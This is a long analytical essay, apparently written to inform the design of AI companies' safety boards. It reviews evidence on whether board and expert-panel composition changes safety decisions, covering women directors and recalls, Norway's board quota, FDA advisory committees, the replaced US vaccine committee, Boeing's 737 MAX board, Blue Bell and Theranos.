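*Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, published in The Conversation, reports that companies with at least one woman on the board made minor recalls 120% more often than companies with all-male boards. These recalls are revealing because they involve problems, such as misprinted labels, that executives told the researchers are easy to hide from regulators. Having one woman on the board made no difference to how quickly companies recalled life-threatening products, but companies with at least two women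 recalled them almost a month sooner than companies with all-male boards.

Kaitlin Wowak suggested in the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* that it takes more women on a board to affect serious recalls because companies have the most to lose from them. Lone dissenters in Stasser and Titus's student groups also failed to persuade the other members. Even two women would usually be a minority on a board, so they probably affected recalls by persuading other directors or by making executives expect questions and act sooner.

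The study compares each company with itself over time, so a lasting difference between companies, such as a stricter culture, can't explain the result. But a company that is becoming more careful, perhaps under a new chief executive, might appoint women and speed up its recalls for the same reason. Wowak and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including a test for reverse causality, but none is as convincing as random assignment.

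They also acknowledge that their data can't show why adding women changed recalls. Women directors may follow rules more closely or care more about customers. Men may also take fewer risks if they expect the women to disapprove, although the men on Italian and Spanish promotion committees reacted to female colleagues in the opposite way. The reason matters for AI companies because directors who mainly follow rules would have less effect where few rules cover when to withdraw a product, while directors who worry about customers could still make a difference.

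### Norway's quota

In December 2005, Norway gave its public limited companies two years to fill roughly 40% of their board seats with women or face liquidation. Women's share of the seats rose from about 5% in 2001 to about 40% by early 2008. The quota reduces the selection problem because companies had to change their boards whether they wanted to or not.

Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar concluded in 2012 that the quota had cost shareholders money. Share prices fell by an average of 2.6% in the five days around the first announcement, mostly at companies with all-male boards. The market value of these companies later dropped by about 20% relative to their assets. Ahern and Dittmar pointed to the new directors' youth and inexperience.

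Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, found serious problems with this evidence. The minister announced his support for a quota on a Friday in February 2002 and retracted it the next day. Share prices fell on the Monday, after investors had learned that a quota was less likely.

Even that fall may have been due to chance. Ahern and Dittmar treated the returns of 94 companies as independent, but shares on the same exchange tend to rise and fall together. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between any two companies, the true margin of error for the average return is about 3.2 times (√(1 + 93 × 0.1)) as large as a calculation that assumes independence would give. After a correction of this kind, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

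The long-term loss of value was also no longer statistically significant when Eckbo and colleagues left out five large government-controlled companies. These companies had met the quota early and did relatively well in the financial crisis, probably because their state connection gave them easier access to money. The share of directors who had recently been chief executives stayed at about 17%, so boards did not lose much top-level experience.

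Share prices are weak evidence of whether boards behaved differently, which is the more useful question for a safety board. Matsa and Miller (2013), in *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership*, studied the decisions themselves and found that companies under the quota laid off fewer workers. In their 2012 draft, they compare 104 listed Norwegian companies with similar companies, in Norway and elsewhere in Scandinavia, that the quota did not cover. The chance that a company under the quota would cut its workforce by more than 1% in a given year fell by 25 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a large change given that the average was 32%.

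Labour costs rose by 4.1% of assets and profits fell by the same amount. Revenues, other costs, mergers and joint ventures changed little. The effects were strongest at companies that had no women on their boards beforehand. They also appeared where directors were older and more experienced, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The size of the increase in employment is less certain. Matsa and Miller first estimated it at 36%, but adjusting for unusual companies reduced the estimate by as much as two-thirds.

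Eckbo and colleagues repeated the profit comparison with data up to 2013 and a broader group of companies. Profits were lower only in 2008, and the overall effect was no longer significant. They think the quota probably did not cause the fall, because the financial crisis may have hit public and private companies differently. But a company whose board avoided layoffs during a recession would also have lower profits then and not afterwards. This criticism therefore weakens Matsa and Miller's result on layoffs less than their result on profits. Matsa and Miller also found no similar difference between these companies in the previous global recession.

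The new directors seem to have influenced their companies partly by choosing executives who thought as they did. A board's makeup can therefore affect decisions the board never votes on, as long as it can hire and dismiss the people who make them, which an advisory council cannot do.

### Financial risk

Companies with more women directors have steadier share prices, but *Women on board* (Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, 2016) concluded that the women are not the reason. The study covered US companies outside finance from 1996 to 2010 and, after accounting for other differences between companies, found that having more women directors had no effect on risk. If that is right, the steadier prices don't show that women directors are generally more cautious.

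One such difference might be a company's attitude to social responsibility. A company that treats its customers and workers well may face fewer unpleasant surprises, and may also be more eager to appoint women and more attractive to them. Its share price would then be steadier and its board more diverse, even if the women on the board had no influence. Sila and colleagues also found that less risky companies were more likely to appoint women, but this effect was too small to explain much.

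In German banks, adding women to the top team was associated with slightly more risk. In *Executive board composition and bank risk taking*, Berger, Kick and Schaeck (2012) studied changes in these teams that followed mandatory retirements, because a bank can't time these to suit a new strategy. Raising the share of women by 13 percentage points increased risk-weighted assets, a measure of how risky a bank's lending and investments are, by 0.15 percentage points of total assets. Risk-weighted assets averaged about 60% of total assets, so the increase was tiny, and it was only weakly significant. Lowering the team's average age by five years raised the same measure by 2.66 points.

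The women who joined the boards had much less executive experience than their colleagues, which may explain the increase better than their sex does. These executive boards ran the banks, while separate supervisory boards oversaw them, so the result is more relevant to a company's managers than to its safety board.

Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2018), in *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, studied about 1,500 large, medium and small US companies from 1996 to 2014. They combined differences in directors' sex, age, ethnicity, education, financial expertise and experience on other boards into one index of diversity. Companies with more diverse boards had steadier share prices, less debt and more stable policies. No single kind of diversity accounted for the results.

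To deal with the selection problem, Bernile and colleagues used the diversity of the directors who lived within a nonstop flight of each company's headquarters. Directors prefer short journeys, so a company near a diverse pool will tend to have a more diverse board, and airline routes should not otherwise affect how much risk the company takes. The results held up, but the test is less convincing if companies in well-connected cities differ in other ways, such as by recruiting better managers.

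Their result doesn't contradict the null result of Sila and colleagues, who looked only at the share of women. Adding a woman with the same background as her colleagues may change little, while a board whose members differ in many ways at once may decide differently.

Bernile and colleagues explain the steadier results with a theory by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in which differing views prevent extreme decisions. Suppose each of five directors has a preferred level of risk, which varies from one proposal to the next with a standard deviation of 10, and the board chooses the average. If the correlation between any two directors' preferences is 0.8, the board's choices vary with a standard deviation of 9.2. If the correlation is 0.2, the standard deviation falls to 6.

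The average choice is the same in both cases, so diversity of this kind makes a board less erratic but no more careful. Directors who all tend to underestimate a danger would still underestimate it, but more consistently. However, averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the more diverse boards also borrowed less.

Companies with more diverse boards also spent more on research and development and obtained more patents for each dollar. An AI release is more like a research project than a loan, so evidence that diverse boards are careful with debt is a poor guide to how they would treat a new model. Diversity reduced risk less when markets were volatile, which Bernile and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of deciding quickly in a group that disagrees. A safety board may have the same difficulty when it has to respond to a competitor's launch or a break-in.

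A 2017 law in Pakistan also brought more women onto company boards. Shakeel and Khawaja, in *Gender diversity in corporate boards and firm risk-taking*, found that debt and swings in earnings fell afterwards, but they found no significant effect on the part of share-price volatility that is specific to each company.

*Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms*, a meta-analysis, concludes that women on boards reduce the downside risk that comes with poor transparency, without discouraging investment in growth. But pooling studies does not remove the selection problem. If many of the studies compare steady companies that attract women with riskier ones that don't, the average will contain the same error.

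All these studies measure risk to the company or its investors. A product can injure people without moving the share price much, especially if the harm takes years to appear or nobody traces it to the product. Board diversity could therefore affect recalls even though Sila and colleagues found no effect on share prices.

### The values of women who become directors

Experiments with students and the general public often find that women avoid risk more than men do. In *Beyond the Glass Ceiling* (2011), Adams and Funk tested whether this is also true of directors. They surveyed the directors and chief executives of all of Sweden's listed companies, and 628 replied. In one question, they asked respondents to imagine winning a million kronor and being offered an investment that was equally likely to double the amount invested or lose half of it within two years. The average gain would be 50,000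 kronor for every 200,000 invested, but a cautious person might still keep the money.

The female directors were willing to invest slightly more than the male directors. They also cared less about security and tradition and more about excitement and novelty. Among Swedes in general, women were more attached to tradition than men and less interested in excitement. The differences between male and female directors remained when Adams and Funk compared men and women on the same boards.

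Women who reach a board have come through years of competition for senior jobs, and more cautious women may have avoided that competition or lost it. Some evidence comes from Sweden, where employees appoint directors to represent them. The women they appointed were less willing to take risks than other women directors. A company that recruits its women directors from other companies' executives shouldn't expect them to be more cautious than the men they replace.

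Women directors also cared more than men about the welfare of other people and less about power, which could matter for safety. Adams and Funk cite research showing that directors with such values more often side with workers, customers or others whose interests conflict with those of shareholders. This would fit the results on layoffs and recalls, in which a company spends money to protect someone else. It would also explain why women directors have little effect on debt or share-price volatility, where no such conflict is obvious. Similarly, women judges on US appeal courts changed men's votes only in the area of law where women themselves voted differently.

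Women may also make boards monitor the chief executive more closely. According to Adams and Funk's summary, a 2009 study by Adams and Ferreira found that chief executives' jobs depended more on performance where boards had more women, but its results on company value were ambiguous. Sila and colleagues cite other research linking women's presence to better attendance at board meetings. Directors who attend meetings and ask questions could improve oversight of an AI release without being more cautious about it.

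The evidence that women change what boards do is strongest for layoffs, because a law forced companies to add women directors. However, the layoff evidence comes from one small country around the time of a financial crisis. The evidence is weaker for recalls and monitoring, because companies in those studies mostly chose their own directors. Studies of financial risk that handle selection better are less likely to find that women alone make companies safer.

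### Diversity of opinion

A director's sex is a poor guide to their values, even where the average difference between men and women is large. The biggest gaps Adams and Funk found were about half a standard deviation. If men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen woman would care more about other people's welfare than a randomly chosen man about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

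Researchers tend to infer directors' opinions from biographical facts. Bernile and colleagues call three parts of their diversity index "cognitive", but these are education, financial expertise and board experience. *Board Ancestral Diversity and Firm Performance Volatility* (Giannetti and Zhao, 2018) uses directors' ancestry. Such facts may be related to opinions about debt or strategy, but they would be very indirect evidence of how much risk a director would accept from an AI system.

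Adams and Funk asked directors about their values but could not link the answers to what companies did, because in many cases only a few members of a board had replied. The published dissents of Chinese directors are no substitute for such a survey, since they leave out disagreements that directors settled in private or never voiced.

A safety board could measure its own diversity of opinion fairly easily. Before a meeting, each member would privately write down how likely they think a release is to cause serious harm, and what likelihood would make them refuse it. They would answer once before reading management's briefing and again afterwards. Differences in the first answer would show disagreement about the facts, while differences in the second would show disagreement about acceptable risk. If their estimates of harm ranged from 1% to 40% before the briefing and from 2% to 4% after it,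 they might have learned something important from it, or management might have talked them out of a disagreement the board needed to have.

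## Public expert panels whose votes are recorded

AI companies don't publish how the members of their safety boards vote, but some government panels publish their members' votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular medicines, and the law generally requires these meetings to be public. Transcripts record the members' votes and the financial ties they disclosed, and anyone can look up what the agency did next. Researchers can therefore study whether a panel with different members would have voted differently, and whether a different vote would have changed the agency's decision.

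### How the FDA's committees work

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. It usually publicly invites nominations and appoints standing members for up to four years, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing office. The health secretary or the FDA commissioner can also appoint members directly and remove them. Members question the company and the agency's staff, then cast nonbinding votes on questions from the FDA.

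Before each meeting, members declare investments, grants and other interests that the outcome could affect. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict, or grant a waiver if it needs that person's expertise. Across 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025, it sent 496 invitations, which led to 15 exclusions and one waiver. In 2019 the agency withdrew its public guidance on how it judges conflicts and did not replace it, which GAO criticized.

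The FDA can also add temporary members for a single meeting. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that temporary members made up half the voters at 88 meetings. At 18 of these meetings, only the temporary or only the permanent members agreed with what the FDA later did. The temporary members agreed in 12 of the 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, an agency that picks half the voters after it knows the question has unusual influence over a panel's makeup.

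### Financial ties and votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter disclosed a conflict. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, and 23 of those had both a split vote and some voters with conflicts. At those 23 meetings, voters with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug.

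Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, typically by two or three votes, but the majority never changed sides. The voting models predict this for lopsided votes, and 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous. If a panel votes 10–3 for a drug and three supporters have industry ties, removing them still leaves a 7–3 majority in favour.

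Conflicts of interest did change the outcome of a vote in 2005, when a panel considered whether three painkillers (COX-2 inhibitors) should stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often ties change a panel's advice. Lurie and colleagues cite the meeting, but it fell outside the years they studied.

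The kind of financial tie seems to matter a great deal. Lurie and colleagues found no clear effect of ties to the company whose drug was under review, but they could test this in only 11 meetings. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members. The odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to its maker as for members with no ties, and almost five times as high for members who served on advisory boards for that company alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

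Even a large bias in one member has a small effect on a big panel's decision. Suppose 13 members each have a 70% chance of voting for a drug, and a bias multiplies one member's odds of doing so by five. That member's chance rises to 92%, but their vote decides the outcome only when the other 12 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. The chance of a majority for the drug therefore rises by less than two percentage points. The effect would be greater if the member persuaded others, if several members shared the bias, or on a five-person safety committee, where one vote is more often decisive.

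In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on how much members' ties affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in a drug's favour, compared with those without.

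Some ties also escape the usual checks. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that at 38% of FDA panel meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group received money from the company whose drug was under review, and often no one disclosed the representative's link to the group at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

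### The cost of excluding people with ties

Excluding every adviser with industry ties can also remove expertise. Kyle and Camara found in *Experts and Financial Ties* that these advisers published more and won more research grants. In their model of voting, advisers with ties were more skilled and more likely to support a drug, but removing the ties would change their votes only slightly.

In 2007, Congress effectively shut out experts with conflicts of interest by capping the number of waivers the FDA could grant them. It lifted the cap in 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that after Congress imposed the cap, the average expertise of members fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Supporters of the law had presumably expected stricter panels. The drugs under review may also have changed over those years, so the law might not account for the whole increase.

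AI companies face the same problem, and Pham-Kanter's results suggest a compromise. A researcher who advises several competing developers may be a safer choice than one who advises only the company whose model is under review.

### Better members or longer discussion

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) compares how different members voted on the same question at FDA meetings from 2007 to 2020. Government scientists were about six percentage points less likely to vote for approval than members from outside government and research institutions. Women were more reluctant than men to approve when the question involved weighing risks against benefits, but otherwise voted similarly. These differences were small compared with the differences between cases.

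Canen and Iaryczower then built a model of how panels learn during a meeting and used it to simulate changes to the panels. Replacing the members with government scientists, or with researchers from the ten leading institutions, often raised the chance of a correct recommendation slightly. Abolishing discussion lowered that chance by more than ten percentage points at eight of the 15 committees, even though members could read the research beforehand. Members apparently learned a lot from questioning the company and the FDA's staff. Judging by the model, nearly all the committees kept asking questions until every member was ready to stop, so one doubtful member could prolong the questioning.

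In the simulations, a recommendation is "correct" if it matches the model's estimate of a drug's merits. That estimate is based on what the presenters said, not on what later happened to patients, so the simulations are weaker evidence than the votes themselves. But if they are roughly right, an AI safety board would lose more by not questioning engineers than it would gain by recruiting more eminent members.

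### How often the FDA follows the advice

By late 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 88% of its drug committees' votes from 2010 to 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). It had approved 97% of new drugs that received a favourable vote and 33% of those that received an unfavourable one. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

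New evidence may have justified many of these late approvals, but the FDA usually didn't call the committee back to consider it. In eight cases, a committee voted on the same drug twice. Six of the second votes reversed an earlier rejection, and the FDA approved all eight drugs.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues attribute part of the difference between studies to timing. If the FDA takes more than a year to approve a drug, it looks strict in a study that stops counting after 12 months but lenient in a longer one.

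The FDA was less strict about products already on sale. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Zhang found that the agency did not follow 13 of 27 votes on safety actions, and in 12 of those 13 it did less than the committee advised. Daval and colleagues, who studied only prescription drugs and allowed more time for the agency to act, found that it followed 23 of 26 such votes. If AI companies behave similarly, a safety board may find it harder to restrict a model that customers already use than to delay a new one.

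Agreement between a committee and the FDA doesn't prove that the committee changed the agency's decision. The members may have persuaded the agency, but the agency may also have already reached the same conclusion, or arranged the meeting to favour the answer it wanted. The approval rate is 64 percentage points higher after a favourable vote than after an unfavourable one, but this difference would overstate the vote's effect if weak evidence led both the members and the FDA to reject a drug. Even if the vote caused the whole difference, the biased member in the 13-person example would raise a drug's chance of approval by only about one percentage point.

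The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. In 2021, the agency's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later, the FDA authorized the dose without consulting the committee again.

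### Aducanumab

The most famous case in which the FDA overruled a committee concerned aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail, then reported that a high dose had worked in one of them. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether that trial could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

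The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had never voted on that argument. Three of its members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study.

Different committee members could hardly have given a clearer answer. The FDA controlled both the question and the decision, so it could accept that the trial was weak and still approve the drug. RAPS lists several other drugs that the FDA approved after unfavourable votes, including eteplirsen in 2016 and selinexor in 2019. The committee had advised waiting for the results of a trial of selinexor, but the FDA approved the drug without them.

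Few patients took aducanumab. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug. The FDA's advisers could only resign, but Medicare could act on its doubts because it controlled payment.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines, and appointed others. The FDA, by contrast, overruled its Alzheimer's advisers but did not dismiss them. The immunization committee's votes have more legal force than those of the FDA's committees. Most insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC agrees, and the committee itself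 decides which vaccines a federal programme supplies free to children who are uninsured or on low incomes.

Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had plagued the old committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. His department also gave a more political reason, that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of members until 2028. Critics replied that members already had to declare conflicts and abstain from votes that affected their interests. They also objected that several new members had publicly attacked Covid-19 vaccines or vaccine policy.

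The new committee soon departed from its predecessor's advice.

| Question | Advice before the replacement | Vote after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | No preference between vaccines with and without it | June 2025: use only vaccines without it (5–1, one abstention) |
| Covid-19 vaccine | June 2024: everyone aged six months or older (11–0) | September 2025: individual decision, usually with a clinician (12–0) |
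| Hepatitis B vaccine at birth | Nearly all newborns | December 2025: individual decision if the mother tests negative (8–3) |

The Covid-19 votes are the least useful comparison. By 2025 most people had some immunity, the old committee had been considering narrower advice, and the FDA had restricted the vaccines' approval a few weeks before the new committee voted. The evidence on hepatitis B had changed much less, so the change of members explains that vote more convincingly. The CDC adopted the new hepatitis B advice later in December.

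Kennedy did not always wait for the committee. He withdrew the recommendation of Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women in May 2025, before he dismissed the old members. In January 2026 the CDC cut back the childhood schedule to resemble Denmark's, which the government presented as following a successful peer country. Techdirt's *Trump Attempts To EO America Into Mimicking Denmark's Vaccination Schedules* (2026), a post on a blog scathing about Kennedy, reported no sign that the new committee had asked for the change. It also cited a Danish official's objection that Denmark has free healthcare for everyone and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against.

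The American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Public Health Association and other groups sued. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The injunction put both the schedule changes and Kennedy's remaking of the committee on hold because he had not followed the law on how federal agencies must make such decisions. The government appealed in May, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026), and in June President Trump used an executive order to pursue the Danish model.

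At that point the committee still had too few members to vote, according to *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reported that critics feared the government's new charter for the committee would let Kennedy restrict access to vaccines further. In November, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) in IDSA Reporter, published by the professional society for infectious-disease doctors, quoted advice to check what the CDC publishes against other sources.

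Many states and doctors had already stopped relying on the committee. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in 2025 to issue their own vaccine advice, and a group of northeastern states did the same. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a schedule that still recommended vaccines the government had dropped. The main trade group for health insurers promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would cover every vaccine that was on the committee's list as of September 1, 2025.

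### The members and the person who appoints them

The hepatitis B vote is strong evidence that replacing a panel's members can change its advice. It is much weaker evidence about any particular feature of makeup, such as expertise or financial independence, because Kennedy replaced everyone at once. The selection problem is also most extreme here, since he probably appointed the new members partly for their opinions. An equally qualified group picked at random might have kept the old advice.

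The January schedule change suggests that the appointer mattered more than the panel. Kennedy was willing to act without the committee even after he had chosen its members, so keeping the old members might only have made his policy slower and more embarrassing. That could still have been useful, because a health secretary who overrules a hostile committee has to defend the decision himself, as the FDA did over aducanumab, while one who replaces its members can present the same decision as expert advice. An AI company that replaced its safety board could benefit similarly, because outsiders would see a board approving each release and might not ask who had left it.

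Rules against financial conflicts do not protect a panel from dismissal. Kennedy gave conflicts as a reason for the dismissals, so a rule meant to make a panel more independent can also be used to justify removing it. Fixed terms would have helped only if the secretary could not end them early.

The change in the committee's votes also had less effect on children's vaccinations than it might have, because states, doctors and insurers could compare the new votes with the old ones and decline to follow them, and a court could enforce rules on how the government forms such a committee. An AI company's customers would usually not know that its safety board had changed its mind, and they could not stop a release even if they did.

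## Oversight boards in safety failures outside AI

Records of accident inquiries and lawsuits show who sat on an oversight body, what its members knew and what they could have stopped. It is harder to establish whether other members would have acted differently, but some records contain good clues.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

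Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware ruling, let their main claim proceed and described the board's conduct in detail. The shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 company documents, but a judge must accept well-supported allegations at that stage, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

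Many of Boeing's directors were political insiders or executives with financial expertise. They included a lobbyist who had joined the board in 1997, a private-equity executive and a retired admiral. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was also the chairman. The board had the power it needed to oversee safety. It approved the MAX in August 2011, and three people at that meeting said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about the schedule, the choice of engine and the penalties in customers' contracts, then left the remaining decisions to Muilenburg's predecessor as chief executive.

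Boeing's board knew very little about the safety of the 737 MAX. None of its five committees was responsible for safety, although the boards of Southwest, Delta and several other airlines had committees for it. Middle managers handled employees' safety concerns in an internal group that did not report to the board. Boeing's lawyer conceded in court that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the directors on MCAS before the first crash.

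Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first emailed the board about the October 2018 Lion Air crash a week after it happened, and told the directors that the company believed the 737 MAX fleet was safe. The directors' first call about the crash was optional. The agenda for their December meeting set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, two weeks before the second 737 MAX crash, the directors decided to postpone any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

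An aeronautical engineer on Boeing's board might have asked in November 2018 why a reading from one sensor could make MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control system, push the nose down. By then, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

However, the board already had a member with experience of putting safety first. As head of the medical-device company Medtronic, Arthur Collins had begun every board meeting with product quality and safety. He did not propose that Boeing's board devote a meeting to quality until after the second crash, and even then he worried about seeming to have lost confidence in management. When the board met in April 2019, it spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX and examined MCAS critically for the first time.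 Mostly the same directors had spent a few minutes on the subject in December, so a second disaster changed the board's behaviour before its makeup changed much.

The board set up a temporary safety committee that April and a permanent one in August. Employees also gained a way to get their complaints to the company's leadership. The retired admiral, Edmund Giambastiani, chaired the temporary committee and was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions.

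The settlement required Boeing to appoint another director with a background in aerospace or safety oversight, keep at least three such directors, and have an independent chair, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. Boeing also had to hire an ombudsman for employees who feared retaliation. HeraldNet reported that eight of the 13 directors from the time of the crashes would be gone by January 2022. Insurers, rather than the directors, paid the $237.5 million. If directors object more when they fear penalties, as the Chinese studies suggest, that insurance removed one reason for Boeing's next board to object more.

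In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to make a repair, and nobody had recorded this. The board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers by Boeing. A month after the accident, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after two earlier 737 MAX crashes reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

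Boeing's factories therefore still had problems after the board had had a safety committee for more than four years. This is weaker evidence about the committee itself, because outsiders don't know which problems it caught. Nobody had written down the removal, so reports to the board could not have mentioned it, and only someone checking the work on the factory floor could have found it. An AI company's safety board could similarly miss a mistake in how employees ran tests if it sees only the results.

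### The duty to monitor critical risks

The case against Boeing's directors relied on a duty that a Delaware court described in the 1996 Caremark case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps the board informed about the company's central compliance risks, and must then monitor that system.

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had five positive tests for the bacterium in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the growing problem, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of it until the first recall, in February 2015. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule about what managers had to report.

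Directors have wide discretion over how they design the system, and the court asks whether they tried to create one, not whether it worked well. Strine cites a case in which customers had died, but a court dismissed the claims against General Motors' directors because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board. The standard is hard for shareholders to meet, but Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the Boeing ruling as one of several in recent years that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after a product-safety disaster.

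Neither ruling requires directors to have expertise in the product. Zurn described the backgrounds of Boeing's directors, but she based her legal conclusions on the missing committee, the lack of regular discussion and the information that never reached the board. Microbiologists on a food company's board could still be liable if they never asked about listeria, and a board of bankers would probably avoid liability by regularly reading food-safety reports.

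Directors' personal ties matter at a different point, when a court asks whether the board could fairly decide to sue the company's own managers. The shareholder in *Marchand* had to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors, and the lower court had accepted those doubts for only seven. The eighth was W.J. Rankin, who had started at Blue Bell in 1981 as an assistant to the chief executive's father and had risen to chief financial officer. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him.

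The lower court had considered Rankin independent because he once voted against the chief executive on whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman. Strine disagreed, because suing someone is a much more serious step than disagreeing with them about governance. By the same reasoning, a safety board member who sometimes dissents on small matters may still be unable to oppose a friend on a major release.

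OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have this duty too, but how much it requires of them is less clear. Both rulings concerned products under detailed regulation, and far fewer rules set safety standards for AI models. The suits also seek compensation for the company's losses, so the duty only indirectly protects people whom a product might injure.

### Theranos

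The duty to monitor assumes that directors can act on what they learn. At Theranos, which claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger, the founder could overrule the directors. By 2014 its board included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, former senators and retired military commanders. Two members, the surgeon Bill Frist and the epidemiologist William Foege, had medical training, but neither specialised in laboratory testing.

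John Carreyrou reports in *Bad Blood* (2018) that from late 2013, each share held by Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, carried 100 votes, which gave her more than 99% of the total. George Shultz, a director, later testified that the board never took votes because they would have been pointless.

George Shultz, a Theranos director, had a grandson, Tyler, who worked at the company. Tyler told him in 2014 about problems with the tests, but Shultz believed Elizabeth Holmes, the founder. A director who had run a laboratory might have known which quality-control records to ask for. Even with those records, that director could only have tried to persuade Holmes, resigned, or gone to a regulator.

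An earlier board had more power. According to Carreyrou, its directors decided in 2008 to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked them out of it. The director who had asked the most searching questions, former Apple software head Avie Tevanian, had left under pressure the year before, after questioning what Holmes was telling the board. In 2016 federal regulators found that one of the company's laboratories put patients in immediate jeopardy, and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years.

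### NASA's safety panel and the loss of Columbia

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was expert and well informed, but it could only advise. Congress created it after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Broad and Hulse (2003) report in *NASA Dismissed Advisers Who Warned About Safety* that its members came from industry and universities and had wide access to NASA's facilities, managers and technicians.

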